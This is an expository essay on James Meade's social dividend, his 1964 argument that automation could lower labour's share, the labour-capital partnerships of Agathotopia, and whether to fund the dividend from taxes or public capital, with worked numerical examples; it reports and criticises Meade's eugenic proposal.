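# James Meade's social dividend and Agathotopia: who should receive the income from capital when labour's share falls

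## The social dividend and the 1964 argument about automation

James Meade (1907–1995) was a British economist who shared the 1977 Nobel prize for his work on international trade and payments. He worked with the young economists around Keynes in the early 1930s and later headed the British government's economic staff. Atkinson and Weale (2000), in *James Edward Meade*, write that the conflict between economic efficiency and a fair distribution of income occupied him for much of his professional life.

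One of Meade's answers was the social dividend, his term for an equal, unconditional cash payment by the state to every citizen, at rates that may vary with age. Most people now call it a basic income or a citizen's income. Meade first proposed it in 1935. In 1964 he made it part of his reply to a new worry, that automation might send most of a country's income to a few property owners. His late books, *Agathotopia* (1989) and *Liberty, Equality and Efficiency* (1993), combine the payment with firms that workers and capital owners share.

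### The social dividend from 1935 to 1948

Meade introduced the idea in *Outline of Economic Policy for a Labour Government*, a paper he wrote in 1935 for a policy subcommittee of the Labour Party. He hoped that the New Fabian Research Bureau, a socialist research group, would publish it as a pamphlet. Two of the bureau's leading figures, G. D. H. Cole and Evan Durbin, advised against it, and the paper stayed unpublished until 1988.

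In that paper the dividend follows a long transfer of property to the state. Nationalising an industry does little for equality on its own, because the state compensates the old owners with government debt and then pays them interest on it. Meade wanted taxes on private capital so that the state could acquire this debt, the rest of the national debt, and perhaps land as well. The government would then keep the profits, interest and rent, and could pay out part as a social dividend and invest the rest. It would pay out more when few investments looked profitable and less when many did. Van Trier (2018), in *From James Meade’s ‘Social Dividend’ to ‘State Bonus’*, points out that Meade had not yet committed himself to equal shares, since the government was to distribute the money "on any desired principle of equality".

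He made that commitment a year later in his textbook *An Introduction to Economic Analysis and Policy*, which proposed an equal dividend for everyone. *On Citizen's Income and related topics*, the Citizen's Income Trust's compilation of Meade's writings, records that the money could now come from income tax as well as from the profits of public enterprises. The textbook also proposed that in a slump the state would raise the dividend, with newly created money if necessary, until consumers' extra spending had lifted the profits of public firms enough to cover the cost.

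Neither text explained how a government would run such a scheme. Van Trier conjectures that Meade found a practical method in the work of Juliet Rhys-Williams, a Liberal campaigner. Her book *Something to Look Forward To* (1943) offered an alternative to the Beveridge report, the plan for contributory social insurance that shaped Britain's post-war welfare state. The historian Peter Sloman, in the Citizen's Income Trust's *Beveridge's rival*, reports that she proposed paying each person 20 shillings a week, funded by a flat 45 per cent income tax. Her scheme did not involve public ownership. She was hostile to socialism and saw the payment purely as social security.

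Meade discussed her scheme in *Planning and the Price Mechanism* (1948) and gave it his own label, "social dividend", which she never used. He also called her its first proponent, so many readers never learned that he had got there before her. He found four advantages in it:

- Administration would be simpler, since one payment would replace pensions, unemployment and sickness benefits, children's allowances and the allowances in the income tax.
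- People would have more personal freedom. Officials would no longer test their means, or check whether they were really ill or really looking for work.
- The scheme could make incomes much more equal.
- The government could change the payment quickly to prevent inflation or a slump.

Meade worried that a social dividend would weaken the incentive to work. Some people might do less if they could count on an income without a work test, and the tax needed to pay for it would take a large share of any extra earnings. The Citizen's Income Trust adds that low-paid workers paid no income tax at the time, so their marginal tax rate would have risen the most. Rhys-Williams's version required recipients to be working, looking for work or unable to work, but enforcing that rule would have brought back much of the administration the scheme was meant to remove.

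The Treasury official Herbert Brittain objected to the cost. By his figures, which Sloman quotes, the state would pay out £2,280 million to relieve needs that Beveridge's plan could meet for about £700 million. That comparison overstates the burden, because many households would get back in cash roughly what they paid in extra tax. High tax rates on additional earnings would still be a problem. Meade concluded only that the scheme deserved serious examination, and *Market Socialism* (1948), The Spectator's review of the book, described his support as carefully qualified.

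Van Trier finds three roles for the dividend in these early writings. As a redistributive instrument, it relieves poverty and evens out incomes. As a steering mechanism, it controls total spending. As a societal framework, it belongs to a different arrangement of property in which all citizens share the income from capital. The first two roles can conflict, since a poor household needs a steady sum and a government fighting inflation may want to cut it. The societal framework bears most directly on who should receive the income from capital, and it is the role Meade developed in 1964.

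It is uncertain where Meade got the term "social dividend". As a student he had been a disciple of Major C. H. Douglas, whose Social Credit movement blamed unemployment on a lack of purchasing power and took up the slogan "Dividends for All". He also belonged to a discussion group around Cole, who used "social dividend" in a 1935 book and said he had advocated such payments for years. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, two theorists of market socialism, also used the phrase. Lange at first wanted to divide the money in proportion to wages, until Lerner objected that this would distort people's choice of work. But Lange's articles began to appear only in 1936, too late to explain Meade's paper. Van Trier thinks Cole is the most probable source, but when he asked Meade in 1989, Meade said he could not remember.

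### How automation could lower labour's share

Meade (1964), in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, starts from the fact that a wage has two functions. It reflects how plentiful labour is, which guides how employers use it, and it is the income most people live on. A wage that leads employers to use labour efficiently may be a very poor income.

To guide the use of labour, the wage should equal the value of what one more worker would add to output. This efficient wage can be far below average output per worker. If ten workers produce £1,000 of goods a week and an eleventh would add only £20, a wage of £20 gives the ten workers £200 between them and leaves £800 for the owners of the land and machines. This split results from paying each worker what an additional worker would add, without any cheating or monopoly.

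Meade had seen a severe form of the problem in Mauritius, a sugar island he wrote about in 1961. The death rate had fallen sharply after the elimination of malaria, and he expected the labour force to grow by half within fifteen years. Low wages would encourage the sugar estates to weed by hand instead of importing herbicides, and would help a new tea industry compete with Ceylon. But wages on the estates rose by about 45 per cent between 1956 and 1959, while the cost of living stood still, because trade unions were trying to win a share of the estates' wealth. Meade understood the unions' motive but expected high wages to hold back employment. In the limiting case, where one more worker would add nothing to output, the efficient wage is zero and the whole national income goes to the owners of property.

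Meade thought automation could push a rich country in the same direction. New machines raise output per head but may need very few people to run them. If they need fewer workers than the number entering the workforce plus those released when old machines are scrapped, the rest must find jobs elsewhere, perhaps on equipment that firms had thought obsolete or in domestic service. The efficient wage might then fall in absolute terms. Even if it did not, output per head could rise faster than the value of an additional worker. Labour's share, the proportion of total income that people receive for work, would then fall, an outcome Meade regarded as possible but not certain.

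How much it matters depends on who owns the property. In the United Kingdom in 1960, the wealthiest 5 per cent of people owned 75 per cent of personal wealth. Large fortunes also earned higher returns, partly because their owners had better advice and could spread their risks. Meade put the effect on incomes into a formula:

*i* = *p*(1 − *q*) + *lq*

Here *q* is labour's share, and 1 − *q* is the share that goes to property as profit, interest and rent. For any group of people, *p* is the percentage of all property income that the group receives, *l* is its percentage of all earnings, and *i* is its percentage of total income. For the 5 per cent of the population with the highest incomes in 1959, Meade estimated *p* at 66 and *l* at 17.

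| Labour's share (*q*) | From property, *p*(1 − *q*) | From earnings, *lq* | Share of total income (*i*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 per cent | 9.9 | 14.5 | 24 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 16.5 | 12.8 | 29 per cent |

A fall of ten percentage points in labour's share therefore raises the richest 5 per cent's share of total income by about five points, even though their shares of property and earnings have not changed. This happens because they receive 66 per cent of the income from property but only 17 per cent of earnings. If property were so evenly spread that they received only 5 per cent of the income from it, the same fall in labour's share would reduce their share of total income from about 15 to 14 per cent.

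These figures are rough. Meade took the values of *p* and *l* from income before tax, and had to piece together an estimate of *q* because tax returns left out capital gains and much other property income. He also held *p* and *l* constant, though automation might well change both, for instance by raising the pay of a few technicians. The calculation illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast. It shows why he concentrated on ownership. If efficiency fixes the wage, and the wage fixes *q*, a government that wants a more equal result has to change *p* or redistribute income afterwards.

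If it did neither, and automation cut *q* drastically, Meade expected Britain to become "a wealthy edition of Mauritius". A few automated industries would earn enormous profits, and much of the population would compete for low-paid work as butlers, footmen and kitchen maids. He called this the Brave New Capitalists' Paradise and found it hideous.

### Four alternatives

Meade considered four ways out, which he named a Trade Union State, a Welfare State, a Property-Owning Democracy and a Socialist State.

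In Meade's Trade Union State, unions or the law set a minimum real wage above the efficient level. He conceded that this might do little harm inside a fully automated factory, where each machine needs a fixed crew whatever the crew costs. Elsewhere, employers would hire fewer people. If the minimum covered only some industries, workers shut out of them would crowd into the others and drive wages there lower. If it covered every industry, some people would have no work. The government could ration work by shortening hours or keeping the young, the old and married women out of jobs, and Meade thought this the least bad version. But it would stop workers from providing services that other workers would buy at a lower price.

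Meade used "the Welfare State" to mean taxing the rich to subsidise the poor. He thought this policy had a decisive advantage over minimum wages, because it avoids the damage they do by letting the wage fall to its efficient level. He still found it insufficient. With labour's share very low, taxes would have to be steeply progressive to equalise incomes, which would discourage work, saving, innovation and risk-taking. Redistributing income also leaves the ownership of property unchanged. People with capital can refuse a bad employer or stand up to an official because they can live on their savings for a while, whereas people without it need the next wage or benefit payment. Meade therefore objected to very unequal ownership even where taxes had made incomes fairly equal.

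A property-owning democracy is a society in which private property is spread roughly equally among citizens. Everyone would receive a large part of their income from investments, and insurance companies and investment trusts would pool small holdings to spread the risk. Work would become more a matter of choice, so employers would have to pay well for unpleasant jobs. People who preferred painting or acting could live modestly without depending on rich patrons.

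To see what stood in the way, Meade asked why some fortunes grow faster than others. The growth rate of a person's property, *k*, is

*k* = *S*(*E* + *VK*) / *K*

where *K* is the property, *E* is earnings, *V* is the rate of return and *S* is the proportion of income saved. Earnings help small properties to catch up, because even modest savings from a wage are large compared with a small *K*. The rate of return works the other way, since big investors earn more on each pound. Saving is ambiguous: the rich can afford to save more, but have less need to. Inheritance would break fortunes up if people married at random, but the rich tend to marry the rich. Meade added luck to these forces and admitted that economists knew very little about the balance between them.

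In the 1964 book, the social dividend appears in the discussion of the Socialist State, which is based on public ownership. If the state owned all property, it could leave the wage at its efficient level, collect the profits and "pay out an equal social dividend to every citizen". The resulting incomes would resemble those in a perfectly equal property-owning democracy, because citizens divide the return on capital equally in both cases. The state would not have to manage every firm whose profits it received, and Meade later built his plans for financing the dividend on this point.

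Meade favoured a mixture of private and public ownership because each had an advantage that the other lacked. A state with income from its own property can save and invest for the future with lower taxes, which do less harm to incentives. Private property gives people security and independence, which a government dividend cannot fully replace. Meade supposed that as people acquire more private property, the benefit of adding to it shrinks and the cost in taxation grows, so the best mixture lies somewhere in between, though he could not say where. His "hunch" was that Britain, where the state owed more than it owned, had too little public property and far too unequal a distribution of private property. It concerned only the direction of change, and the formula for *i* cannot settle whether he was right because the formula leaves out security and independence.

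### The six-point programme

Meade ended with six measures for the United Kingdom, most of which he meant to supplement the welfare state and not to replace it:

1. A progressive tax on inheritances, with a rate that depends on the total a person has received in gifts and bequests over a lifetime. Wealthy people would then have a reason to leave money to those who had inherited little.
2. The same tax on gifts between living people, to stop owners from avoiding it by giving their property away before death.
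3. An annual progressive tax on wealth, to produce a budget surplus with which the state would pay off the national debt or buy income-earning property.
4. Help for people with little property to build some up, through profit-sharing schemes in firms, investment trusts, and the sale of council houses to their tenants by instalments.
5. Education policies to give children of equal innate ability an equal chance.
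6. Measures to lower the fertility of people with low earning capacity relative to that of high earners.

The fifth measure could work against the others. Meade warned that equal opportunity might increase inequality of wealth in the long run, because able people from any background would earn more and accumulate property. Spending extra money on the weakest pupils would counteract this, but might add less to national output than training a few specialists. He did not know which kind of spending would add more, and called for research.

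The sixth proposal was openly eugenic. Meade described himself as a radical in politics and a believer in eugenics. He wanted public services to make contraception available to everyone, particularly to what he called "problem families", and he wanted the tax system to favour high earners with children over high earners without. He ruled out compulsion, and said he would not support such measures merely to spread property more evenly. He argued that once society had removed unfair advantages, high earnings would increasingly reflect innate ability and useful service, so encouraging high earners to have more children would improve the population.

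That argument depends on a society that Meade had not yet shown how to reach, and it treats earning power as a guide to inherited worth. The evidence was also weak: his discussion of inherited ability used a table of IQ scores by social class from the psychologist Cyril Burt, and in a 1992 note Meade acknowledged severe criticism of how Burt had collected and presented the figures. He maintained only that, to the extent that the tests measure something inherited, the children of very high or very low scorers would tend to score closer to the average than their parents. The five other measures do not depend on this argument or its evidence.

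Meade also saw emigration as an obstacle. A country that taxed large fortunes heavily might lose enterprising people to countries that did not, so he wanted the liberal countries to keep their policies broadly similar.

The six points do not include the social dividend. The wealth tax would give the state some of the property it needed to pay one, but Meade set no date or amount. He mentions profit-sharing only briefly in the fourth measure, as one of several ways for people with little property to acquire some.

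## How partnership firms would share income

Profit-sharing was a minor item in the 1964 programme, but in *Agathotopia* (1989) Meade made it the basis of a new kind of firm. The book is written as a traveller's report. In *La empresa participativa*, a Spanish extract from it, Meade (1995) describes looking for Utopia, the perfect place, and finding instead Agathotopia, the good place, whose people had tried only to make good institutions for imperfect people. Their firms are labour-capital partnerships, which divide their net income between investors and workers by paying both the same rate of dividend.

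### Two kinds of share

Meade (1993) set out the rules in *Can We Learn a 'Third Way' from the Agathotopians?*, and the P2P Foundation's *James Meade's Proposals for Labor–Capital Partnership* reproduces the passage. People who put risk capital into the firm hold capital shares, which are comparable to ordinary company shares and can be sold. People who work there hold labour share certificates, or labour shares, which are different from labour's share of national income, *q*. Each labour share belongs to one worker, who cannot sell it. Both kinds of share earn the same dividend.

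An illustrative firm earns £1,000,000 a year after all its other costs. It has 600,000 capital shares, held by investors, and 400,000 labour shares, split equally among 20 workers. Each share pays a dividend of £1, so each worker receives £20,000 and the investors receive £600,000 in total.

In an ordinary company, workers can gain at the owners' expense by pushing wages up, and owners can gain at the workers' expense by holding wages down. In the partnership, the numbers of shares fix the split at 60 to 40. While those numbers stay the same, either side can get more only if the dividend rises, which also pays the other side more.

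Meade states plainly that when a worker leaves or retires, the firm cancels that worker's labour shares. David Reisman, in his biography *James Edward Meade* (2018), writes instead that the worker sells them back to the firm at the market price. A sale would give the departing worker a lump sum, whereas cancellation benefits everyone who still holds a share.

Workers who lose their jobs against their will keep their labour shares, according to Reisman until the normal retirement age. Tronti (2023), in *Full Employment Reloaded*, finds similar protection in the version of the scheme that Meade published in 1995. This protection removes an incentive to dismiss workers. Suppose one of the 20 workers adds only £18,000 to the firm's income. If the firm could dismiss that worker and cancel the shares, it would have £982,000 to divide among 980,000 shares, and the dividend would rise slightly. Because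 a dismissed worker keeps the shares, the firm would instead have to divide the £982,000 among a million shares, and the dividend would fall to about £0.98.

When the firm retains profit, it issues new capital shares to workers and investors alike, equal in value to the dividends each holder has given up. Suppose it keeps back £200,000 to buy machinery and pays a dividend of only £0.80, so that each worker gives up £4,000. If a capital share sells for £10, each worker receives 400 of them and can keep or sell them after leaving.

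Without this rule, a worker close to retirement would pay for machines whose returns would go to other people, and would have good reason to vote for a bigger payout. Economists have long suspected that incentives like this lead worker cooperatives to invest too little. The rule also turns workers into owners of ordinary property, which was Meade's aim in 1964. But somebody has to price the shares. Tortia (2025), in *The economics and finance of dividend-based labor remuneration and tradable shares*, notes that a cooperative whose shares have no market would have to estimate their value, for instance from expected future income. A partnership outside the stock market would face the same problem.

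### What Meade expected partnerships to achieve

Meade developed the scheme in the 1980s, when British economists were preoccupied with stagflation (high inflation combined with high unemployment) and the country had recently been through a year-long coal strike. He thought partnerships would help in four ways.

Partnerships would reduce conflict between workers and investors. A wage claim in a partnership is partly a claim against the workers' own dividends, so Reisman expects strikes to lose their purpose and unions to focus on individual grievances and the relative pay of different grades. Meade said only that the arrangements would greatly reduce the areas of conflict. Workers and investors could still disagree about anything that affects them differently, such as safety, hours or the closure of a plant.

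Sharing income would also help protect jobs in a recession, because pay would fall with the firm's income. If the illustrative firm's income fell by a tenth, the dividend would drop to £0.90 and each worker would receive £18,000, but all 20 could stay. A firm with fixed wages would be more likely to lay people off.

Sharing income might also make people work harder, though the effect could be small. A worker whose extra effort adds £1,000 to the firm's income collects only £20 in dividends, and would collect less in a larger firm. Meade knew that money alone might not be enough and hoped for a cooperative spirit as well, which Reisman thinks is easier to sustain in small firms, where colleagues can see who is slacking. Wadhwani (1987) reviewed an earlier version of the scheme in *Profit-Sharing and Meade's Discriminating Labour-Capital Partnerships* and judged its effect on productivity ambiguous.

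The fourth benefit, more jobs, depends on the terms for new workers.

### Why newcomers would receive fewer shares

Suppose an unemployed person applies to the illustrative firm and would add £18,000 a year to its income. The table shows what happens if the firm gives the recruit as many labour shares as everyone else, or fewer.

| | Firm's income | Total shares | Dividend | Recruit receives | Each existing worker receives |
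|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recruit | £1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | £1.000 | – | £20,000 |
| Recruit with 20,000 shares | £1,018,000 | 1,020,000 | £0.998 | £19,961 | £19,961 |
| Recruit with 17,000 shares | £1,018,000 | 1,017,000 | £1.001 | £17,017 | £20,020 |

If the recruit receives as many shares as each existing worker, every existing worker loses £39 a year and the investors together lose about £1,200. The workers and investors would turn the recruit away, even though the firm would produce more and the recruit may have no other job. If the recruit receives 17,000 shares instead, everyone gains a little.

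In general, if the dividend is *d*, the recruit adds *m* to the firm's income, and the firm issues *n* new labour shares, the dividend rises whenever

*m* > *nd*

The recruit must add more to the firm's income than the new shares would cost at the old dividend. In the example, the recruit must therefore receive fewer than 18,000 shares. If the recruit could earn only £15,000 elsewhere, both sides can gain from a bargain.

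In a 1986 letter that Reisman quotes, Meade told the economist Dennis Snower that insiders in a successful business must let outsiders join on terms that do not give the newcomers "all the profits of success" that the insiders enjoy.

He reached this rule through the theory of worker cooperatives, firms whose members control the business and share its earnings. In the standard model, which Benjamin Ward published in 1958, members try to maximise income per head. If they must share equally, they admit a recruit only when that person would add at least as much as the average member receives. Tortia notes that, strangely, such a cooperative might produce less when the price of its product rises. A higher price raises the value of an extra worker's output in proportion, but it raises income per head by a larger proportion because fixed costs such as rent stay the same. The last member to join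 then brings in less than the average, so the others would be better off with fewer members.

Cuomo (2015), in *Economic Democracy and Business Governance in Meade's Works*, traces Meade's response in two steps. Meade first proposed an "inegalitarian cooperative", which paid new entrants no more than the value their work added. This dealt with the hiring problem, but the cooperative still had trouble financing its investment and working capital. Meade then brought in outside investors as partners and called the result a discriminating labour-capital partnership, where "discriminating" means the unequal treatment of newcomers.

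Under this rule, only recruits are paid the efficient wage described in the 1964 book. If a firm keeps hiring until an additional worker would add no more than that worker could earn elsewhere, labour goes where it is most useful. In the book, efficiency required the same low wage for everybody, and the whole surplus went to property owners. In a partnership, existing workers keep a claim on part of that surplus.

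Wadhwani doubted that the rule would reduce unemployment. He argued that partnerships might turn out to have no effect on it once economists model how pay is set instead of taking it as given. The table assumes that the recruit accepts 17,000 shares, so it cannot show what terms workers would bargain for in an economy full of such firms.

### Cooperatives and Weitzman's share economy

Martin Weitzman's *The Share Economy* (1984) offered another route to full employment. Workers would receive an agreed percentage of a firm's revenue or profit instead of a fixed wage, and the owners would continue to decide whom to hire. Suppose the illustrative firm pays 40 per cent of its income to its workers. If a recruit adds £18,000 to that income, the owners keep £10,800 of it, so they will want to hire, whereas they would refuse if they had to pay a fixed wage of £20,000.

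The existing workers pay for this, because their pool grows by only £7,200 but is now shared among 21 people, so each one's income falls from £20,000 to about £19,390. This gives them a strong reason to oppose new hiring, and Weitzman's plan works best if they cannot prevent it. Meade's rule lets the firm hire the same person without cutting anyone's pay, but only by giving workers unequal shares. An ordinary cooperative avoids both the pay cut and the inequality, but it may not hire the person at all.

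Some real cooperatives are more generous than the model assumes. In a letter of 1985, Meade observed that the Mondragon cooperatives, a large group in the Basque Country, seemed to aim to provide employment rather than to maximise existing members' income. If most firms behaved like that, the newcomer rule would be less necessary.

### Unequal pay for equal work

In the last row of the table, two people doing the same job receive £20,020 and £17,017. A trade unionist would say that unions exist to prevent this.

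Meade told the sociologist Ronald Dore in 1985 that the divide between insiders and outsiders was closer to present-day reality than the divide between labour and capital. Equal pay protects people who already have good jobs, but it can keep out others who would gladly do the same work for less. A recruit who would otherwise be unemployed is better off with the job, even at lower pay than existing workers receive.

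This is a good reply as long as the recruit sees it that way. In *Insider Power, Wage Discrimination and Fairness*, Fehr and Kirchsteiger (1994) ask why firms rarely use two-tier pay, when standard theory predicts that selfish insiders with secure jobs would happily let newcomers in at lower pay and that the market would then clear. They argue that newcomers care about fairness, so low relative pay can cost the firm more in lost effort than it saves in wages. In the illustrative firm, the existing workers would be worse off for having hired anyone if resentment reduced what the recruit adds even slightly, from £18,000 to £16,900. Fehr and Kirchsteiger did not model Meade's firm, but their argument identifies a weakness in his case. Wadhwani likewise argued that several tiers of pay might suit neither firms nor workers.

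In the long run, the rule can also shift income from labour to capital. Suppose the firm's income stays at £1,000,000, and it replaces each of its 20 workers on retirement with someone willing to work for £17,000. Once all 20 have been replaced, workers receive £340,000 in total and the capital shares earn £660,000. Labour's part of the firm's income has fallen from 40 to 34 per cent, although nobody took a pay cut. Cancelling the retired workers' labour shares has raised the dividend, with most of the benefit going to capital. Workers recover some of it if they hold capital shares from retained profit, but a partnership cannot by itself guarantee later generations of workers the same share of income as the founders.

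### Risk to workers

In a pure partnership, a worker's entire pay would depend on one firm's performance, whereas an investor can spread money over dozens of companies.

One remedy is to pay part of the income as a fixed wage. Tronti reports that Meade's 1995 version combined a modest wage with dividends on labour shares. Suppose the illustrative firm pays each worker a wage of £10,000 and halves the number of labour shares, leaving everyone's income unchanged in a normal year. If the firm's income then falls by a tenth, each worker receives £18,750 instead of £18,000, and the investors bear the difference. But the wage brings back some of the old conflict, since workers can again gain at the investors' expense by raising it.

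Workers could also sell their capital shares and put the money into investment funds. Reisman stresses that Meade wanted a mixed economy, in which people who preferred a steady pay cheque could work for an ordinary company or the civil service. Every citizen would have the social dividend to fall back on.

Workers on fixed wages also face a risk, because a fixed wage does not protect them from losing their jobs. Tortia cites six studies, published between 1989 and 2022, and two reviews. They largely confirm that worker cooperatives have more variable pay but more stable employment than investor-owned firms, mainly because cooperatives adjust pay rather than jobs.

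These studies support Meade's claim that flexible pay can save jobs in a downturn, but they provide less evidence about his other claims. Cooperatives differ from partnerships in who controls them, and people who join cooperatives may be unusually willing to accept variable pay in return for security. The studies compare job stability, so they don't show whether unequal shares would lead firms to hire more outsiders.

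Other existing schemes are further from Meade's design. Profit-sharing usually adds a bonus to a fixed wage, and employee share ownership gives workers ordinary capital shares. A firm can adopt either without changing how it decides whether to hire, so the results of such schemes, good or bad, would be weak evidence about partnerships.

### Control and finance

According to Reisman, workers would elect half the board and investors the other half, and the board would appoint the managers. Each share of either kind would carry one vote at the annual meeting. An equally divided board can deadlock, and workers may disagree among themselves. For example, some will want more colleagues to lighten the workload, while others will worry about their dividends.

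The single dividend prevents many of these disputes, since a plan that raises it helps all shareholders, and issuing capital shares makes older workers less hostile to investment. Disagreements about risk are harder to resolve, because a project with a large possible profit and a real chance of ruin may appeal to an investor who holds many other shares, but not to a worker who could lose their job. Tortia cites research suggesting that cooperatives make more cautious decisions than investor-owned firms for this reason. Reisman fairly complains that Meade left others to work out how a partnership would resolve such conflicts.

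Investors might put their money elsewhere, because they would give up half the seats on the board and would need assurance that the workers could not issue themselves more labour shares. In return, the workers could not raise their own income without raising the investors' income too, and investors would gain from every recruit who adds more to the firm's income than the new shares cost. A partnership should find it easier to raise money than a cooperative that offers outsiders no vote, but it may well find it harder than an ordinary company does.

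A government could make up the difference with a subsidy, arguing that partnerships benefit the unemployed as well as their own members. Wadhwani found the case for a subsidy far from conclusive. He warned that if firms set pay separately, the economy could become more prone to stagflation, which partnerships were supposed to cure.

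## Paying the social dividend from taxes or from public capital

A worker's income in one of Meade's partnerships would depend on a single firm, so every citizen of Agathotopia also receives a social dividend that does not vary with those earnings. The Citizen's Income Trust quotes four aims that Meade set for the dividend in the 1989 book: more equality, less risk for individuals, better incentives for low earners and a simpler welfare state. Meade considered paying for it from taxes or from the income on publicly owned capital. Taxes could finance a dividend fairly soon, but perhaps at rates that would discourage work and enterprise. Public capital would allow lower tax rates, but the state would need decades to acquire it.

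### What the dividend does in Agathotopia

The dividend makes incomes more equal because everyone receives the same sum, while people with higher incomes pay more of the tax. It also reduces risk. Suppose a partnership worker earns £20,000, pays half of it in tax and receives a dividend of £10,000, leaving a disposable income of £20,000. If the firm has a bad year and pay falls by a tenth, the worker pays £1,000 less tax and receives the same dividend, so disposable income falls by £1,000, or 5 per cent.

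Meade argues that a social dividend can make low-paid work more attractive, even though people receive it whether or not they work. His example, reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *James Meade's Proposals for a Social Dividend*, compares two people who each receive 100 when out of work. The first receives a benefit of 100 that stops on taking a job, and so gains nothing from a job that pays less than 100. The second receives a social dividend of 80 and a conditional benefit of 20, keeps the 80 in work, and so gains from any job that pays more than 20 after tax.

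The example assumes that the state withdraws the conditional benefit all at once. Where it withdraws benefits gradually as earnings rise, as Britain now does with Universal Credit, people already keep part of a low wage, so the dividend has a smaller advantage.

Meade preferred the dividend to a negative income tax for its simplicity. Under a negative income tax, the state tops up low incomes and reduces the payment as income rises. The two schemes can leave people with the same amount of money, but a negative income tax payment has to be adjusted whenever a person's earnings change. The dividend stays the same, and the ordinary tax system takes account of differences in income.

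### The tax-financed version

In 1975 Meade estimated that a dividend at the level of Supplementary Benefit, then Britain's means-tested minimum, would need an income tax of 50 per cent. He thought this too high for most workers, and suggested taxing the first slice of earnings at 75 per cent so that the rate on the rest could be lower. *Agathotopia* again includes a surcharge on the first slice of earnings.

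The surcharge raises money from almost every worker because it falls on the first slice of earnings, but it reduces the reward for an extra hour only for those whose earnings are too low to exceed that slice. Suppose the state taxes the first £100 a week at 75 per cent and everything above that at 45 per cent. Someone who earns £600 pays £300, the same as under a flat 50 per cent tax, but keeps 55p of the next pound instead of 50p.

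The surcharge does so at the expense of the third aim, because it removes part of the incentive that the dividend was supposed to create. Someone with a part-time job paying £80 a week keeps £20 of it, rather than the £40 they would keep under the flat tax. If the figures in Meade's example are pounds a week, the person with the dividend of 80 would need to earn more than £80 before tax to gain from working, whereas £40 would be enough under the flat tax.

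By 1989 Meade was more pessimistic about relying on taxes. In "Topsy-turvy nationalisation", which the Citizen's Income Trust quotes at length, he described a dilemma. Paying benefits only to the poor gives them little reason to try to earn more, because they lose benefit as their earnings rise. Paying everyone an adequate sum might require raising the basic rate of income tax from 25 to 80 per cent, which would leave a worker with 20p of each extra pound earned.

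The 80 per cent is a rough guess, which Meade introduced with "perhaps". A rise of 55 percentage points would bring in more than half of all taxable income if people kept earning as before, so he must have had a generous dividend or a narrow tax base in mind. The Trust notes that he did not explain where the 50 per cent of 1975 came from either. A government could not use either figure to work out what a particular dividend would cost. The trade-off does not depend on these figures. In *Agathotopia*, Meade accepts that a higher dividend does more for equality and security, but that both the payment and the tax weaken the incentive to work.

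### Topsy-turvy nationalisation

Meade's alternative was for the state to own capital while competing private managers ran the firms. The government would first pay off the national debt, then keep saving until it had a national asset, a net stock of income-earning property. It would distribute its share of the return as a social dividend. Walter van Trier notes in *Het basisinkomen als derde weg* that the Agathotopian dividend draws on this asset, whereas Meade supported a payment out of taxes in an earlier article on poverty.

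The name makes sense beside Britain's post-war nationalisations, which gave the state the management of industries but, once it had compensated the owners, little net income from them. In the 1964 book, Meade used two ratios to separate management from ownership:

*Ks* / *K* and (*Ks* − *D*) / *K*

Meade put the value of all the real property in Britain, meaning its land, buildings, machinery and stocks of goods, at about £50 billion. The state managed £21 billion of this, or 42 per cent, but the national debt was £28 billion. After subtracting the debt, the state's net ownership was −14 per cent of the country's property, and private citizens owned claims worth more than all of it. Meade wrote that Britain was a semi-socialist state in how its property was managed but an "anti-Socialist State" in how it was owned.

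Suppose the government buys a £1 billion steel company with newly issued bonds. *Ks* and *D* both rise by £1 billion, so the first ratio rises to 44 per cent and the second stays at −14 per cent. If the government instead uses a £1 billion budget surplus to repay debt, *Ks* does not change and the second ratio rises to −12 per cent. Once it has no debt left, it can lend to firms or to investment trusts that hold shares, which makes *D* negative. A 1964 footnote describes the extreme case, in which the state owns almost everything but manages almost none of it. Meade had therefore already described his 1989 scheme, though he had not yet named it.

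The nearest official figure today is public sector net worth, which the Office for National Statistics publishes. It too was negative in the mid-2020s, by several hundred billion pounds. Unlike Meade's measure, it includes financial assets, such as student loans, and liabilities other than the national debt. Statisticians also usually compare it with annual national income, while Meade compared his figure with the country's whole stock of property, so the two percentages are not comparable. But on either definition, the British state has no net assets from which to pay a dividend.

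Stuart White, in openDemocracy's *Citizen ownership*, reports that Meade's ideal was for the community to own 50 per cent of national assets. White gives no reference for the figure, and Meade's 1964 book sets no target. O'Neill and White (2019), in *James Meade, public ownership, and the idea of a citizens' trust*, write more loosely of "a significant share". In the 1980s Meade drew up a much more modest practical plan for Paddy Ashdown, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, in which a public unit trust would hold 10 per cent of the assets of large private companies. The 50 per cent figure is a useful illustration of the ideal, but there is little evidence that Meade settled on it.

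### How much tax would public capital save?

Suppose national income is 100, of which capital earns 25, and public spending, including the social dividend, is 55. If the state has neither capital nor debt, it must tax all income at 55 per cent. If it owns half the capital, it receives 12.5 from it and needs only 42.5 from taxes. It must raise this from the remaining 87.5 of private income, so the tax rate is 42.5 / 87.5, or about 48.6 per cent.

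| State's net share of capital | Return to the state | Private income | Tax needed | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −14 per cent | −3.5 | 103.5 | 58.5 | 56.5 per cent |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 55 | 55.0 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 12.5 | 87.5 | 42.5 | 48.6 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 25 | 75 | 30 | 40.0 per cent |

The first row uses Meade's ratio for 1964 and assumes that the state pays as much on its debt as capital earns.

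Owning half the capital reduces the tax rate by only 6.4 points because the state was already taxing the return on it. It gains 12.5 but loses 55 per cent of that, about 6.9, in tax, so it is better off by about 5.6. In general, if *g* is public spending as a share of income, *c* is capital's share and *s* is the part of the capital that the state owns, the tax rate is

*t* = (*g* − *sc*) / (1 − *sc*)

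The saving is larger if the state previously taxed capital lightly. If it taxed income from capital at 20 per cent, it would give up only 2.5 in tax to gain 12.5 of that income.

The table also assumes that the state spends its entire return. In a growing economy, its share of the capital would then shrink because private owners would keep adding to theirs. Suppose capital is worth five years' national income, earns 5 per cent and grows by 2 per cent a year. To keep its half, the state must reinvest 5 of the 12.5 it receives. That leaves 7.5 to spend and requires a tax rate of 54.3 per cent, barely lower than with no public capital. Households would need to save less because the state would be saving for them, but the large cut in tax rates would disappear. A national asset can pay for lower taxes indefinitely only to the extent that its rate of return exceeds the economy's growth rate.

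### Acquiring the asset

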